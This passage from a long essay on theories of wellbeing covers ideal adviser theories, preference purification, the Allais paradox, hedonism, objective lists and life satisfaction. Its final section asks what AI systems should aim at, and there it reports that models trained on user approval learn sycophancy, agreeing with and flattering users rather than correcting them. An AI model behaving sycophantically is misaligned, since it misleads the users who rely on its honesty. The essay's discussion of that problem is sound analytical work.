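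That is a good answer to Enoch, but it also limits what a theorist may correct. It justifies telling the man about his allergy, but not obviously calming him down, strengthening his willpower or removing his spite, unless those changes help him see the options more accurately.

### Caviar and the ideal adviser

Better information might change what a person wants, but satisfying the better-informed want may do nothing for them as they are now. James Griffin, who was sympathetic to the informed-desire theory, gave the example of acquired tastes. With enough education he might want caviar, but "you would do me no favour by giving me caviar now". The informed-desire theory seems to imply that the gift is a favour, since it satisfies a desire he would have if he fully appreciated the taste. Heathwood suggests that the theory loses what made desire theories attractive, the idea that nothing can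 benefit someone who is indifferent to it.

In reply to a related worry, Sobel argues that a good can suit someone who doesn't yet want it. If a person would like butter pecan ice cream on trying it, it already suits them, as parents assume when they tell a child to try something because they might like it. This is convincing for butter pecan, because the first spoonful supplies the missing information. Caviar is different, because Griffin would have to change as well as learn, and he would find it unpleasant until he had changed.

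Peter Railton's version of the theory, which philosophers call the ideal adviser theory, avoids the problem. On this view, what is good for Griffin is what a fully informed Griffin would want the actual, uneducated Griffin to have, rather than what the informed Griffin would want for himself. The informed Griffin can love caviar and still recommend that his actual self have a cheese sandwich. He can also take account of the actual man's allergies, habits and limited patience.

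However, the definition doesn't require the adviser to be kind. Heathwood points out that a fully informed version of Griffin might find the real one's ignorance and poor taste pathetic, and wish him ill. The adviser might even feel that anyone so uncultivated should have the caviar anyway. The theory would then imply that whatever this contemptuous adviser wants for Griffin is good for him.

The obvious remedy, requiring the adviser to be benevolent, makes the theory circular. Richard Arneson considered stipulating that the adviser's "sole aim is to advance the well-being of the advisee". But an adviser with that aim needs to know what wellbeing is, which the theory was supposed to explain.

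Barrett's distinction between wanting something for a person's sake and wanting it because it would be good for them might avoid this problem, since an adviser could want things for Griffin's sake without first having a theory of his welfare. But Barrett's example of the parent who would rather a child were decent than well off suggests that such an adviser might knowingly recommend a life that is worse for Griffin. A defender would then have to say which of the adviser's wishes for Griffin count, and would again risk defining them as the ones that concern his welfare.

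### Whether one mind could compare the lives

An adviser also has to understand the lives being compared, and Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that this creates two problems. One, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of Rosati's article, is that fully understanding an option may take emotional capacities that the actual person lacks. For example, if someone freely points out friends' faults, their adviser must empathise with the friends to grasp how much discomfort this causes. But if the person has no empathy, they may be unmoved by what an empathetic adviser wants, much as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order it just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would.

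Rosati's other objection concerns how an adviser would compare different lives. Someone choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream remains the same person either way, but someone choosing between a life of close concern for other people and one of stubborn insensitivity is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Fully appreciating either life requires already being a certain kind of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that no stable character would be left to prefer either.

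Sobel had raised a similar doubt in 1994, with the example of a first kiss. An adviser who has to know what every possible first kiss would be like can experience only one of them as a first kiss. Gwern's outline describes two ways round this. The adviser might live each possible life in turn and remember them all, but the earlier lives would then affect how the later ones felt. Or the adviser might forget each life before starting the next, which keeps every experience fresh but leaves separate, possibly conflicting judgements that some further rule has to combine. L. A. Paul's *Becoming a Vampire* illustrates the same doubt, since nobody can know what it is like to be a vampire without becoming one, and so nobody can compare that life with their present one beforehand.

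Living a life can also distort a person's judgement of it. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* is an online essay about proposals for advanced AI to pursue what people would want if they were better informed. A commenter on the essay notes that someone addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea. An adviser who had experienced the addict's life might share that enthusiasm, but this would be a poor reason to supply the drug.

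Defenders have several replies. Norlin observes that Rosati finds serious difficulties in imagining such an adviser but doesn't prove one impossible. Stephen Campbell, whose reply Gwern summarises, would compare lives in pairs and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Gwern goes further and argues that the objections assume an adviser who never errs, a standard that no system for judging lives should have to meet.

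Tolerating an adviser's errors makes sense if the adviser is a source of evidence about welfare. It is harder to make sense of if the adviser's preferences are what make one life better than another, because there is then no separate fact about welfare for the adviser to get wrong.

Norlin's more promising suggestion is that the adviser may need to know only what the person is capable of knowing. Rosati's own statement of the link between a person's good and what they care about refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Requiring less information avoids the problems of the chameleon and the endless first kisses, but it also lets more mistaken wants count. If nobody has yet discovered the man's cherry allergy, that information is not available, and his considered judgement may still favour the pie.

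### Economists and "true" preferences

Economists ran into much the same problem when experiments showed that people's choices depend on things that seem irrelevant to their interests. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked students to value a coffee mug. Some students received the mug and named the prices at which they would sell it. Others chose between the mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either the mug or money, yet the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers.

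In another experiment, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. An economist who wants to satisfy these workers' preferences has to choose between the ones they express after lunch and the ones they express in the late afternoon.

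Many behavioural economists, who study how real choices depart from the standard model of rational choice, treat such inconsistencies as mistakes. They try to measure welfare by what the person would have chosen without the mistake. Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Thaler, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, illustrate it with a cafeteria where customers tend to take whichever food is most prominent. They want the director to arrange the counter so that customers do better by their own judgement. Their standard is what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control, which is close to Brandt's and Railton's standards.

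Infante and colleagues object that this assumes each person contains an error-free chooser with complete and consistent preferences, and that ordinary psychology merely interferes with it. They call this chooser the inner rational agent, and find no psychological basis for it. Some psychologists do distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking, but it doesn't follow that reflective thinking alone would produce consistent preferences. It may have evolved to assist automatic thinking, and may not be able to run a person's life by itself.

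Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary customer called Joe, who takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is in front. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. SuperReasoner knows precisely how much healthier the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be. But those facts may not determine which is better for him overall, and he still feels drawn to whichever is in front. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of good reasoning that he would break by taking it. If he had to pick one food and stick to it, he could pick arbitrarily, but his choice would reveal nothing about what Joe wanted all along.

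Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If two suppliers sell identical electricity and a confused customer chooses the more expensive tariff, we can safely say the customer would rather have paid less. The tariffs can be ranked by price, regardless of how the customer sees them. There is no similar way to rank a mug against money or an apple against a Mars bar.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, agrees that the inner agent is implausible but thinks purification can do without it. Purified preferences could be the ones a person ought to have, given their actual desires and commitments, even if no part of the person has them yet. This brings the economists' project even closer to Railton's. Thoma objects that people's desires are often too vague to determine a single consistent set of preferences. Someone looking for a flat may want both space and a short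 commute without having an exact rate at which they would trade one for the other. Rationality may require them to settle on a rate, but neither that requirement nor their existing desires need determine which one.

### One person, two corrections

The clearest example is a puzzle the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. In a version discussed by the statistician Leonard Savage, someone draws one of a hundred tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

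| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people offered a choice between Gamble 1 and Gamble 2 take the certain $500,000. Many of the same people choose Gamble 4 over Gamble 3, because a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance and the prize is five times bigger. We'll call one person who makes both choices Nora.

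Nora's choices conflict with expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, which values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each prize by its probability and adding up the results. Let $0 have utility 0, let $2,500,000 have utility 1, and let v be the utility of $500,000. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires

v > 0.10 + 0.89v, so v > 10/11, or about 0.909.

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires

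0.10 > 0.11v, so v < 10/11.

No value of v satisfies both. Yet Nora has made no factual mistake, since she knows every prize and every probability. Thoma grants for the sake of argument that she should change one of her preferences, but the reason would be that they conflict with each other. People with inconsistent preferences can accept a series of trades that guarantees them a loss.

Savage had the same pair of preferences until he compared the gambles ticket by ticket. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble one takes, so only the first eleven matter. On those, choosing between Gambles 1 and 2 is the same as choosing between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage asked himself whether he would give up a sure $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000, and found that he would not. So he kept Gamble 1, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and felt that he had "corrected an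 error". If Nora follows him, her v might be 0.95, which would make Gamble 1 worth 0.95 to her and Gamble 2 about 0.946.

But Nora could just as reasonably trust her other choice. She might decide that the word "certain" had swayed her too much, and that a 1% risk of getting nothing should count the same whether it removes a certainty or lowers an 11% chance to 10%. She would then keep Gamble 4 and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Her v might be 0.6, which makes Gamble 1 worth 0.6 and Gamble 2 about 0.634. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a statistical method that can give this kind of result. They designed it for cases such as a doctor deciding for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. The method estimates how unevenly the patient weighs probabilities and corrects for that unevenness as a bias.

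Now suppose a trustee holds Gamble 1 for Nora and can exchange it for Gamble 2. The exchange makes her worse off if she corrects her preferences as Savage did, and better off if she corrects them the other way. Either correction leaves her consistent and fully informed, and keeps one of her original preferences. Thoma hypothesises that often no psychological fact determines which correction is more faithful to the person's attitude to risk.

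An informed-desire theorist could say that one correction is right because its result is better for Nora, but that relies on a standard of welfare separate from her wants. It is more consistent with the theory to accept that neither gamble is better for her, at least until she makes up her mind. A commenter on Gwern's outline proposes the same for whole lives, treating two lives as incomparable when well-informed versions of a person would disagree about which to recommend. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a method that first sets aside choices a person made when they could not properly attend to or process the information. It then ranks two options only if the person's remaining choices between them agree across contexts.

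The theory of actual wants also faces part of this problem, because applying it requires a measure of how strongly Nora wants things. If economists measure strength from choices between gambles, one of her choices implies that v is above 0.909 and the other implies that it is below. A philosopher who treats strength as a basic psychological fact can avoid the contradiction, but then needs another way to find out how strong her wants are.

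An incomplete ranking is still useful. Any reasonable correction of their wants would have the allergic man leave the pie and the confused customer take the cheaper electricity. But when the corrections disagree, someone who has to act may fill the gap with their own values while claiming to follow the other person's. Thoma thinks this already happens when advocates of nudging assume that consumers "really" prefer the healthier snack. A worker who orders an apple after lunch and a Mars bar at five may have no settled preference between them, in which case a planner who moves the apples to the front is choosing for the worker.

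## The view that wants are evidence of welfare, not what it consists of

A planner who moves the apples to the front may still be doing the worker good if welfare is something other than satisfied wants. The worker's two orders are then conflicting evidence about what is good for the worker, and the planner can check them against other evidence, such as how the snacks affect people's health and how much people enjoy them. On this view, wants matter because people usually want what they believe is good for them, and they are often right.

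In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) defend the view that preferences are evidence of welfare. They discuss cost-benefit analysis, which compares policies partly by what people would pay for their effects. Analysts treat willingness to pay as a sign of preference, and measure welfare by how far preferences are satisfied. Hausman and McPherson object that people don't always have their own interests in mind, and that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. Someone might pay to protect a canyon they will never visit, or buy a medicine that doesn't work. Hausman and McPherson conclude that welfare is not preference satisfaction, but they still defend the economists' practice because it only requires preferences to be reliable signs of what is good for people. They argue that preferences are reliable when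 people are concerned with their own interests and judge reasonably well what will serve them.

### When a choice is good evidence

Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, finds three conditions in Hausman's later work for treating people's preferences as evidence of their welfare. The chooser must have true beliefs about the options, must be competent to judge what is good for them, and must be choosing for their own benefit. If a woman who meets all three conditions is offered a drink containing arsenic, she will leave it alone, and an observer can correctly infer that drinking it would be bad for her. But she might drink it because she doesn't know what arsenic is, or because she is in despair and believes she would be better off dead. She might also drink it knowingly, as the only way to convince the authorities that the water supply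 of millions of people is poisoned. In each of these cases, an observer would be wrong to infer from her choice that the drink was good for her.

The conditions are useful in practice because an observer can check each one. To check beliefs, the observer can supply the missing facts and see whether people choose differently, as the customer with two identical electricity tariffs surely would. To check judgement, the observer can ask people who took the option a year ago how it turned out. To check motives, the observer can ask whom the choice was for. A mildly hungry man who gives his sandwich to a famished stranger knows what he is doing, but his choice is no evidence that going hungry is good for him. The same checks apply to what people choose on a feed or ask of a chatbot.

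When a choice fails one of these checks, the observer can set it aside without working out what the person would have wanted instead. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, Hausman (2012) accepts the consequence that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are not good evidence of welfare. Someone who counts actual wants thinks there is always some reason to satisfy them. Hausman's position leaves room for other considerations, such as freedom and rights, and Hersch adds that an elected government might think it ought to do what voters want.

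The second condition is the hardest to check, because nobody can tell whether people are good judges of their own welfare without some idea of what welfare is. Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment contributes to wellbeing and illness diminishes it, which people agreed on long before any philosopher had a theory to explain them. Hersch points out that platitudes are available mainly where nobody needs to study choices. No platitude covers whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester, or whether the law should require health insurance. In such cases an economist has to argue by analogy that people probably choose sensibly, because the case looks similar to those where we can check their choices against platitudes and find them sensible.

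Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that more work is needed to show that even self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of welfare, or the best evidence available. Hausman has conceded that the conditions taken together "are often not met" (quoted in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*).

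Hersch's main objection is that the same platitudes support other measures just as well. People are usually competent to say how satisfied they are with their lives, so satisfaction surveys are evidence too, as are records of how people feel from moment to moment. These measures mostly agree, but sometimes they conflict badly. In a study by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman, patients reported their pain during a colonoscopy. Their later preferences had almost no correlation with the procedure's length (0.03), but a much stronger one (0.67) with the average of the worst pain at any point and the mean pain over the last three minutes.

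Suppose one patient has ten minutes of pain that peaks at 8 out of 10 and averages 7 over the last three minutes. The average of the peak and the ending is 7.5. A second patient has the same ten minutes and then ten more at a pain level of 2, which lowers that average to 5. The second patient suffers everything the first did and more, but will probably remember the procedure as less bad. If welfare is a sum of momentary feelings, as Kahneman proposed, the second patient had the worse procedure, and preferring it is a mistake caused by faulty memory. But a patient could knowingly accept the extra minutes in exchange for a memory that is easier to live with. To judge whether that patient has chosen badly, we need a view about what welfare is, which the platitudes were supposed to make unnecessary.

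### Pleasure, and the machine that supplies it

Hedonism gives the simplest account of what welfare consists of. The philosopher Roger Crisp distinguishes two questions for any theory of wellbeing: which things are good for people, and what makes those things good for them. Hedonists answer both with pleasure, holding that pleasant experiences are good for people because they are pleasant. On this view, satisfied wants are good evidence of welfare to the extent that people want what they will enjoy.

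Nozick's experience machine is the best-known objection. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to their head and lives through experiences they chose in advance from a large library, believing they are real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, partly because someone floating in a tank is hardly any sort of person. If they are right to refuse, something besides experience matters to them.

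A hedonist can reply that this refusal is itself a preference, so it is only as good as the beliefs, judgement and motives behind it. People may not believe that the machine will never break down, and nobody has tried it, so nobody can judge it from experience. Some would refuse for the sake of their children, although Nozick tried to exclude this motive by letting everyone else plug in too. People may also refuse partly because they are attached to the life they already have. Suppose you learned that you had spent your whole life inside the machine, and someone offered to unplug you into a real life among strangers. If you would hesitate, a preference for reality was not your only reason for refusing to plug in.

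These replies weaken the argument but don't defeat it. Many people would still refuse a machine they fully trusted. A hedonist has to say either that they are all mistaken about their own good or that they care about reality for other reasons. The second answer is more plausible for a scientist who wants to make real discoveries than for Nagel's deceived businessman, who wanted his wife to love him and, if he found out the truth, would surely feel that his own life had gone badly.

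The objection also affects public policy proposals. Hausman (2010) argues against economists who want to make people happy instead of satisfying their preferences, partly because "happiness" is ambiguous and there are serious objections to equating welfare with happiness. He thinks economists do better to keep preferences as their measure, even though preferences are only evidence of welfare.

### Lists of goods, and who writes them

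According to objective list theory, the man in the tank lacks several things that are good for him whether or not he misses them. Typical lists include health, knowledge, autonomy, achievement, friendship and aesthetic experience. These lists match how people talk about what they hope their children will have. But a philosopher's list can seem elitist, as if people who enjoy novels and concerts had assumed that these are good for everyone. Railton's complaint about an alienated conception of someone's good also applies, since a list can include things that don't appeal to the person at all. And unlike hedonists, most list theorists have no single explanation of what makes the items good.

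Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, tries to answer all these complaints by using desires as evidence. On this account something belongs on the list if it is desirable, which means that it passes five tests:

- Most people want it most of the time.
- Most people who get it welcome it, even if they hadn't wanted it.
- The satisfaction it gives lasts.
- People who have it without noticing its value can come to appreciate it.
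- People miss it deeply when they lose it.

Friendship passes, because shy people who never looked for friends are often glad once someone persuades them to try. Revenge fails the third test, because many people want it but the satisfaction soon fades. Health does well on the fifth, because people hardly notice it until they fall ill. Reichlin holds that wants reveal which things are good but do not make them good. The evidence can mislead, as when people badly want something that regularly disappoints them.

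This answers the charge of elitism fairly well, because the judges are ordinary people looking back on their lives, and a taste for opera would have trouble passing the first test. It is a weaker answer to the case of the contented man who has never wanted friends. The tests show that he would probably enjoy friendship if he tried it, so he has a reason to try. But if he is one of the rare people who never would, the tests describe only how other people respond to friendship, and it is unclear why their responses should decide what is good for him. Reichlin answers that the goods suit human nature, but someone convinced by Railton's complaint will probably reject that further claim. The third test also leads Reichlin to doubt that pleasure as such belongs on the list, because most pleasures don't last. But a good meal seems to do a person some good even though it is over in an hour.

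Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed an approach that is less open to the charge of imposing a way of life. Sen, an economist and philosopher, thought that the wants and feelings of people who had adjusted to hardship could not be trusted as a guide to their welfare. His examples include a destitute beggar, a landless labourer and a subjugated housewife, all of whom might say that their lives are going well. Sen proposed looking instead at what people are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in the life of a community. He called these "functionings", and the real freedom to achieve them "capability". Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but the person fasting could eat, so their capabilities are very different.

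Sen declined to fix a list of capabilities and left the choice to public discussion. Nussbaum proposed ten, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation, play and control over one's environment, and argued that governments owe every citizen at least a minimum level of each. Citizens don't have to use these capabilities. Someone with the capability for play can still choose to work all weekend, so the approach is less prescriptive about how to live than a list of goods would be.

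This tolerance makes capability less suitable as an account of welfare. Two women might be equally free to make friends, study and travel, but one might have a much worse life than the other because she spends it alone and miserable. Sen himself distinguished how well someone is doing from how free they are to do well. Capability is therefore a better guide to what a government should provide than to how well a particular life is going. The contented labourer is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on wants, since his wants may have shrunk to fit what he could get.

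### A score out of ten

Most surveys of wellbeing avoid choosing between pleasures, wants and lists by asking people to judge for themselves. Plant (2020), in *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?*, gives the usual wording, which people answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"): "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?" The question takes about thirty seconds and fits easily into any survey. The Day Reconstruction Method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and score how each one felt, takes about forty minutes. The life satisfaction question also lets people apply their own standards, which its supporters regard as democratic.

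Minor events can change how happy people say they are with their lives. Hersch cites experiments in which people reported being happier with their lives as a whole after finding a dime on a copying machine, receiving a chocolate bar, or watching the German football team win a championship match. It is a platitude that a dime does not noticeably improve a life, so checking the evidence against platitudes works well here and reveals some noise in the scores.

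Some researchers and philosophers go further and hold that wellbeing consists in life satisfaction, the person's own judgement of how life is going overall. Plant argues that this theory counts the same lives as good as one version of desire theory does, and may be identical to it rather than a fourth theory alongside hedonism, desire theory and objective lists. Parfit distinguished that version, which counts only "global" desires about one's life as a whole or some large part of it, from one that adds up all of a person's desires. Wanting to spend one's life painting is a global desire, unlike a local desire such as wanting a seat on the bus. People judge their satisfaction with life by comparing the life they have with the life they want, so their score should rise and fall with how far their global desires are met.

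Plant's example of a struggling artist shows that summing all of someone's desires and counting only her global desires can lead to opposite conclusions. The artist is poor, miserable and rejected by galleries, but she firmly judges that her life is better than it would be as an accountant. If her global desire to live as a painter has strength 20, and her everyday desires for warm rooms, sales and a bit of praise add up to 30, then on the summing formula painting scores 20 − 30 = −10. Accountancy, if it satisfied all those everyday desires, would score −20 + 30 = 10. If only the global desire counts, painting scores 20 and accountancy −20. On the summing version, her everyday frustrations make her life worse whatever she thinks of them, and a hedonist would also recommend accountancy if it made her less miserable. Plant therefore holds that the life satisfaction theory, or global desire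 theory, is the only one on which people themselves decide what makes their lives go well.

Nagel's businessman is a hard case for Plant's view that the two theories are the same. He would give his life a nine, although his global desire for a loving family is unfulfilled. The theories agree about him only if his own judgement settles whether he has what he wants, and accepting that gives up desire theory's advantage over hedonism. Plant, who is sympathetic to hedonism, rejects the theory in either form, but still thinks the scores are worth collecting. They are cheap, and since rival theories broadly agree about which lives are better, a score that tracks one theory reasonably well will often work for the others.

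### Asking people what they would choose and what would make them happier

If people always chose what they expected to make them happiest, the dispute between desire theorists and hedonists would matter less in practice. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether they do in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* They surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative telephone sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. Each scenario described two options. One scenario compared a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night with a job that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed about six. Most respondents were asked both which option they thought they would choose and which they thought would give them a happier or more satisfying life. Some were asked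 only one of these questions, so that the researchers could check whether answering one affected answers to the other.

The two answers matched 83% of the time on average across all the scenarios. Most of the mismatches were in one direction, as in the answers to the question about sleep and income.

| | Denver patients | National sample | Cornell students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happier with more sleep, would choose more sleep | 58% | 74% | 29% |
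| Happier with more money, would choose more money | 29% | 18% | 46% |
| Happier with more sleep, would choose more money | 12% | 7% | 23% |
| Happier with more money, would choose more sleep | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The student figures leave out the 8% who expected no difference in happiness. Careless slips by people who always chose what they expected to make them happier would be unlikely to put 12% of the patients in one row and 1% in the other. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, such as friends or a shorter commute, people were more inclined to choose the money than to expect it to make them happier. As a control, the researchers asked students to choose between an apple and an orange. Only 5% of those who expected a difference gave mismatched answers, in no consistent direction.

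To find out what else people cared about, the researchers asked the students to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. They drew some of these from Sen's functionings and Nussbaum's work, and others from psychology. They then used a regression to estimate how strongly each aspect predicted choice with the others held fixed. A one-point rise in expected happiness, on a seven-point scale, went with a rise of 0.46 points on the six-point choice scale. The corresponding figures were 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and for the family's happiness, and 0.06 for social status. Expected happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in students' choices, and adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41%.

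Happiness mattered less in the decisions that students considered important. When asked to choose between following a passion and a more practical career path, 35% expected to be happier with the passion but would choose the practical career, while only 3% expected to be happier with the practical career but would choose the passion. In that scenario, the figure for the family's happiness (0.21) was close to that for the student's own (0.27).

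Some mismatches may have come from weakness of will or from the survey itself. Benjamin and colleagues asked respondents which option they would want themselves to choose, and in 28% of cases it wasn't the one they thought they would choose. The same aspects of life still helped to explain choices after the researchers excluded those cases. Only 7% of the students said any mismatch had been a mistake, while 23% thought they would regret one. Putting the two questions to different people reduced the average gap between the answers from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4, so asking the same people both seems to have exaggerated the difference somewhat.

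One result from the Denver sample supports Plant's argument. Questions about life satisfaction produced mismatches 11% of the time, compared with 17% for each of two questions about happiness. If people judge their satisfaction with life by whether they have what they want, their satisfaction should match their choices more closely than their happiness does.

### What the mismatches leave open

All the choices were hypothetical, and people were predicting their happiness, which they may do badly. Even with real jobs and accurate forecasts, the survey would show only that people sometimes choose an option that won't make them happiest, and not whether choice or happiness is the right measure of their welfare. Benjamin and colleagues point out that economists often take choice to reveal the preferences that define welfare, while psychologists often equate welfare with the happiness people experience.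 The psychologist Christopher Hsee, who had found similar gaps between choice and happiness in earlier experiments, interpreted them as errors in which people give too little weight to how an option will feel and too much to things they can count, such as pay.

Every theory can therefore account for the student who expects to be happier following a passion but chooses the practical career. A hedonist can say that she is choosing badly for herself, or choosing for her parents' sake. An objective list theorist can say that she is giving up some enjoyment for achievement or control over her life, which are also good for her. A desire theorist can say that she wants several things besides happiness and is better off for getting them, and that the regression weights are a first estimate of how much she wants each.

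The desire theorist can also reply to Hausman and McPherson that no one can call a person's choice poor evidence of her welfare without first deciding what her welfare is. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* develops this objection, arguing that platitudes about health and enjoyment give no guidance in the many cases where theories of welfare disagree. It adds that a preference theorist can accept that health and friendship are good for people in themselves, as long as they are ultimately good because informed people want them. An economist who adopted that position could use the same platitudes as Hausman and also explain why they are true.

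This reply is strong when the student knows what both careers involve and has thought about them. It is weaker when people agree that something is harmful before they agree on any theory of welfare. People can see without defining welfare that the woman who unknowingly drinks arsenic has made a mistake, but to explain why, a desire theorist has to appeal either to her wants that are later frustrated or to what she would have wanted if better informed.

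The survey also tests desire theory less directly than it appears to, because it measured what people would choose. Heathwood's version counts only what genuinely appeals to people, and someone might take the $140,000 job without finding it appealing, just as Gosling sets off to see his acquaintance with a sinking heart. What appeals to that person could perfectly match what they expect to make them happy, even if their choice does not. On Barrett's version, it matters for whose sake the student wants her family to be happy. If she wants it only for theirs, she is choosing her career partly for their benefit, and a desire theorist of Barrett's kind would agree with Hausman and McPherson that her choice is poor evidence of what is good for her.

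## Four answers to what an AI system should aim at

People who build chatbots have to choose an aim to train them towards, even though philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Writers on AI have proposed four main aims. A system could do what the user asks, do what the user would want on reflection, try to improve the user's wellbeing directly, or follow norms that people have agreed for the job it does. These aims often lead to the same behaviour, but not when, for example, an amateur novelist tells a chatbot to praise every chapter and never criticise one.

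### Preferences in place of values

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers from the field to find out what researchers mean by values. They gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential papers on training models with human feedback, and kept 94 that treated values as a central topic. Two people read and scored each of the 94.

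Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. Only 9% based values on principles. In 91%, no particular group was named as the one whose values an AI system should follow. The team that trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions was unusually frank, writing that it had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

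These percentages describe one line of research better than the whole field. All four starting papers concern learning from human feedback, so the papers that cite them were likely to rely on preferences. The scoring also took some judgement, and the readers agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, and about 75% of the time on whether it defined values at all. Still, the review suggests that many researchers adopted preferences as a target without arguing for that choice.

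### Doing what the user asks

One serious argument for serving people's requests doesn't depend on desire theory. Even if people can want what is bad for them, a company with hundreds of millions of users may be a worse judge of their lives than they are.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for model behaviour, describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". The rules give every instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override the instructions at the highest level, which mostly forbid serious harm. OpenAI's other instructions come next, followed by those from developers who build products on its models, and then those from users. The lowest level consists of guidelines that context alone can override, so a request to talk like a realistic pirate cancels the guideline against swearing. OpenAI puts as many instructions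 as it can at this level, partly to avoid being paternalistic. If someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model is supposed to write one without first demanding an ethical justification.

Benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, but the company does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if models obeyed only the instructions that fitted OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company "would be in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

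The same reasoning supports personalised models. Suppose 60% of users like blunt feedback and 40% like gentle feedback. A model that gives everyone the same kind will disappoint at least 40%, whereas a model that learns each person's taste could suit everyone. The novelist would get her praise, and a neighbour who wanted harsh criticism would get that.

People's reactions in the moment can conflict with what they say they want from an AI system. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, point out that people ask for accuracy and honesty but reward agreement more consistently than correction, especially when the correction threatens their identity or status. A model trained on their approval therefore learns sycophancy. Hiring professional raters does not solve this, because raters who lack expertise in a subject tend to judge an answer by its fluency, confidence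 and length, and so may prefer a polished legal answer that a lawyer would reject.

A defender of serving requests can reply that doing it well includes sometimes questioning them. OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back when a request seems to run against the user's best interests but respects the user's final decision. This works well for a novelist who asks for unbroken praise without having thought about it. A chatbot could mention once that praise alone won't help her improve, and she could answer that she writes for fun and gets enough criticism at work. It helps much less when someone keeps insisting on something she will later regret. Pushing back also requires some idea of the user's best interests, which her request doesn't provide.

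### Doing what the user would want on reflection

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a more cautious kind of assistant in *Human Compatible* (2019). Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do. The uncertainty gives it a reason to check before acting.

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight to Rome, and the cheapest one leaves at five in the morning. The assistant estimates a 60% chance that the user would be glad of the booking, which would then be worth 10 to them, and a 40% chance that they would hate it, which would make it worth −20. Booking at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first, it books only when the user is happy with the flight, which gives 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, where U is the value of an action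 to the user and E means the average over the possibilities,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of asking first, and the right side is the best the assistant can do without asking.

This result assumes that asking has no downside and that the user's answer matches what they really prefer. The second assumption is a problem in the novelist's case, because she says yes every time she is asked whether she would like more praise. An assistant that took her answers at face value would never have a reason to stop praising her. The assistant has to work out which of her choices express her preferences and which are mistakes.

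The usual way to allow for mistakes, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, is to assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. The standard formula is

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × U(choice))

The number β measures how reliably the person picks what they value. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the option they value most. Suppose the novelist prefers a flattering review to a frank one three times out of four. If β is 1, the formula implies that the flattering review is worth about 1.1 units more to her, since the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. But her choices fit a β of −1 equally well, which would mean that she tends to choose what she values less and that the frank review is worth about 1.1 units more to her.

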